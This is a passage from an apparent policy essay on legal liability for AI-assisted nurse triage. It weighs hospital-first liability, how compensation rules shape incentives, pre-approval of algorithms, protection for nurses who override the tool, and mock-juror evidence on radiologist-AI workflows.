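Hospital-first liability would let the patient claim against the hospital without proving which employee or company had failed. American hospitals already pay for their nurses' negligence, but the patient normally has to prove that someone was negligent. The case for going further is that the hospital chose the tool, set the threshold, trained the staff and keeps the records. Another respondent to the pilot survey thought that the hospital should be responsible, and that strict procurement rules should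 apply before a tool came into wide use.

A compensation rule that applied only to hospitals with a tool could discourage them from improving care. Suppose nurses undertriage 33 of every 100 critically ill patients when working alone and 25 when using a tool, and a court would find negligence in five cases either way. If a hospital that adopted the tool had to compensate all 25 patients, it would pay five times as many patients as before, even though its triage had become safer. To avoid this, the rule would have to cover serious undertriage with or without a tool, or apply only where the hospital had failed to test and monitor the tool properly.

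Green proposes that a government agency should have to justify an algorithm, and show evidence that the planned human oversight works, before using it. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. A public hospital could follow this almost as written. It would have to show, for example, that its nurses catch a reasonable share of wrong suggestions at their normal working speed. This would prevent some harm rather than compensate for it afterwards, but small hospitals might find the research too expensive to do alone.

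### Protecting the nurse: safe overrides and earlier records

Neither way of compensating patients would stop a manager from disciplining a nurse. Protecting overrides from discipline would do that, and it would make rejecting the advice a more realistic option. But protecting only overrides would distort decisions in a new way. If the blame for rejecting correct advice (R in the formula above) fell to zero while the blame for following wrong advice (F) stayed the same, a nurse who wanted to avoid blame should override at the slightest doubt. It would be better to protect any decision the nurse reached with reasonable care, whether or not it matched the advice. A hospital could still discipline a nurse who ignored obvious signs of danger.

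To judge that care, an investigator needs to know what the nurse thought before the advice appeared. A record of that first judgment might also affect who is blamed. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein and colleagues told 282 mock jurors about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. 74.7% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result visible, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it alone first and then again with the AI's result. The lower figure is close to the 56% in the earlier experiment when no AI was involved.

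The difference is large, given that the mistake and the injury are the same in both versions. But the radiologist in the second version also looked at the scan twice, which may have seemed more careful, so the difference may not come from the record of an independent judgment. Triage nurses would not usually assess a patient twice. Deciding before seeing the advice can also make people less willing to accept good advice, so a hospital that requires it could protect its nurses in court but make their triage less accurate.

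AJMC (2026) points out that nobody knows whether reading the scan twice would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality. A related case may matter more for nurses. If a nurse enters level 2, changes it to level 3 after seeing the model's suggestion, and the patient dies in the waiting room, the record would show that the nurse's first entry was right. Jurors might sympathise with a nurse misled by the software, or they might treat the first entry as proof that the nurse knew better. If they treated it as proof, nurses would have good reason never to change an entry to a less urgent level, even when the model was right.
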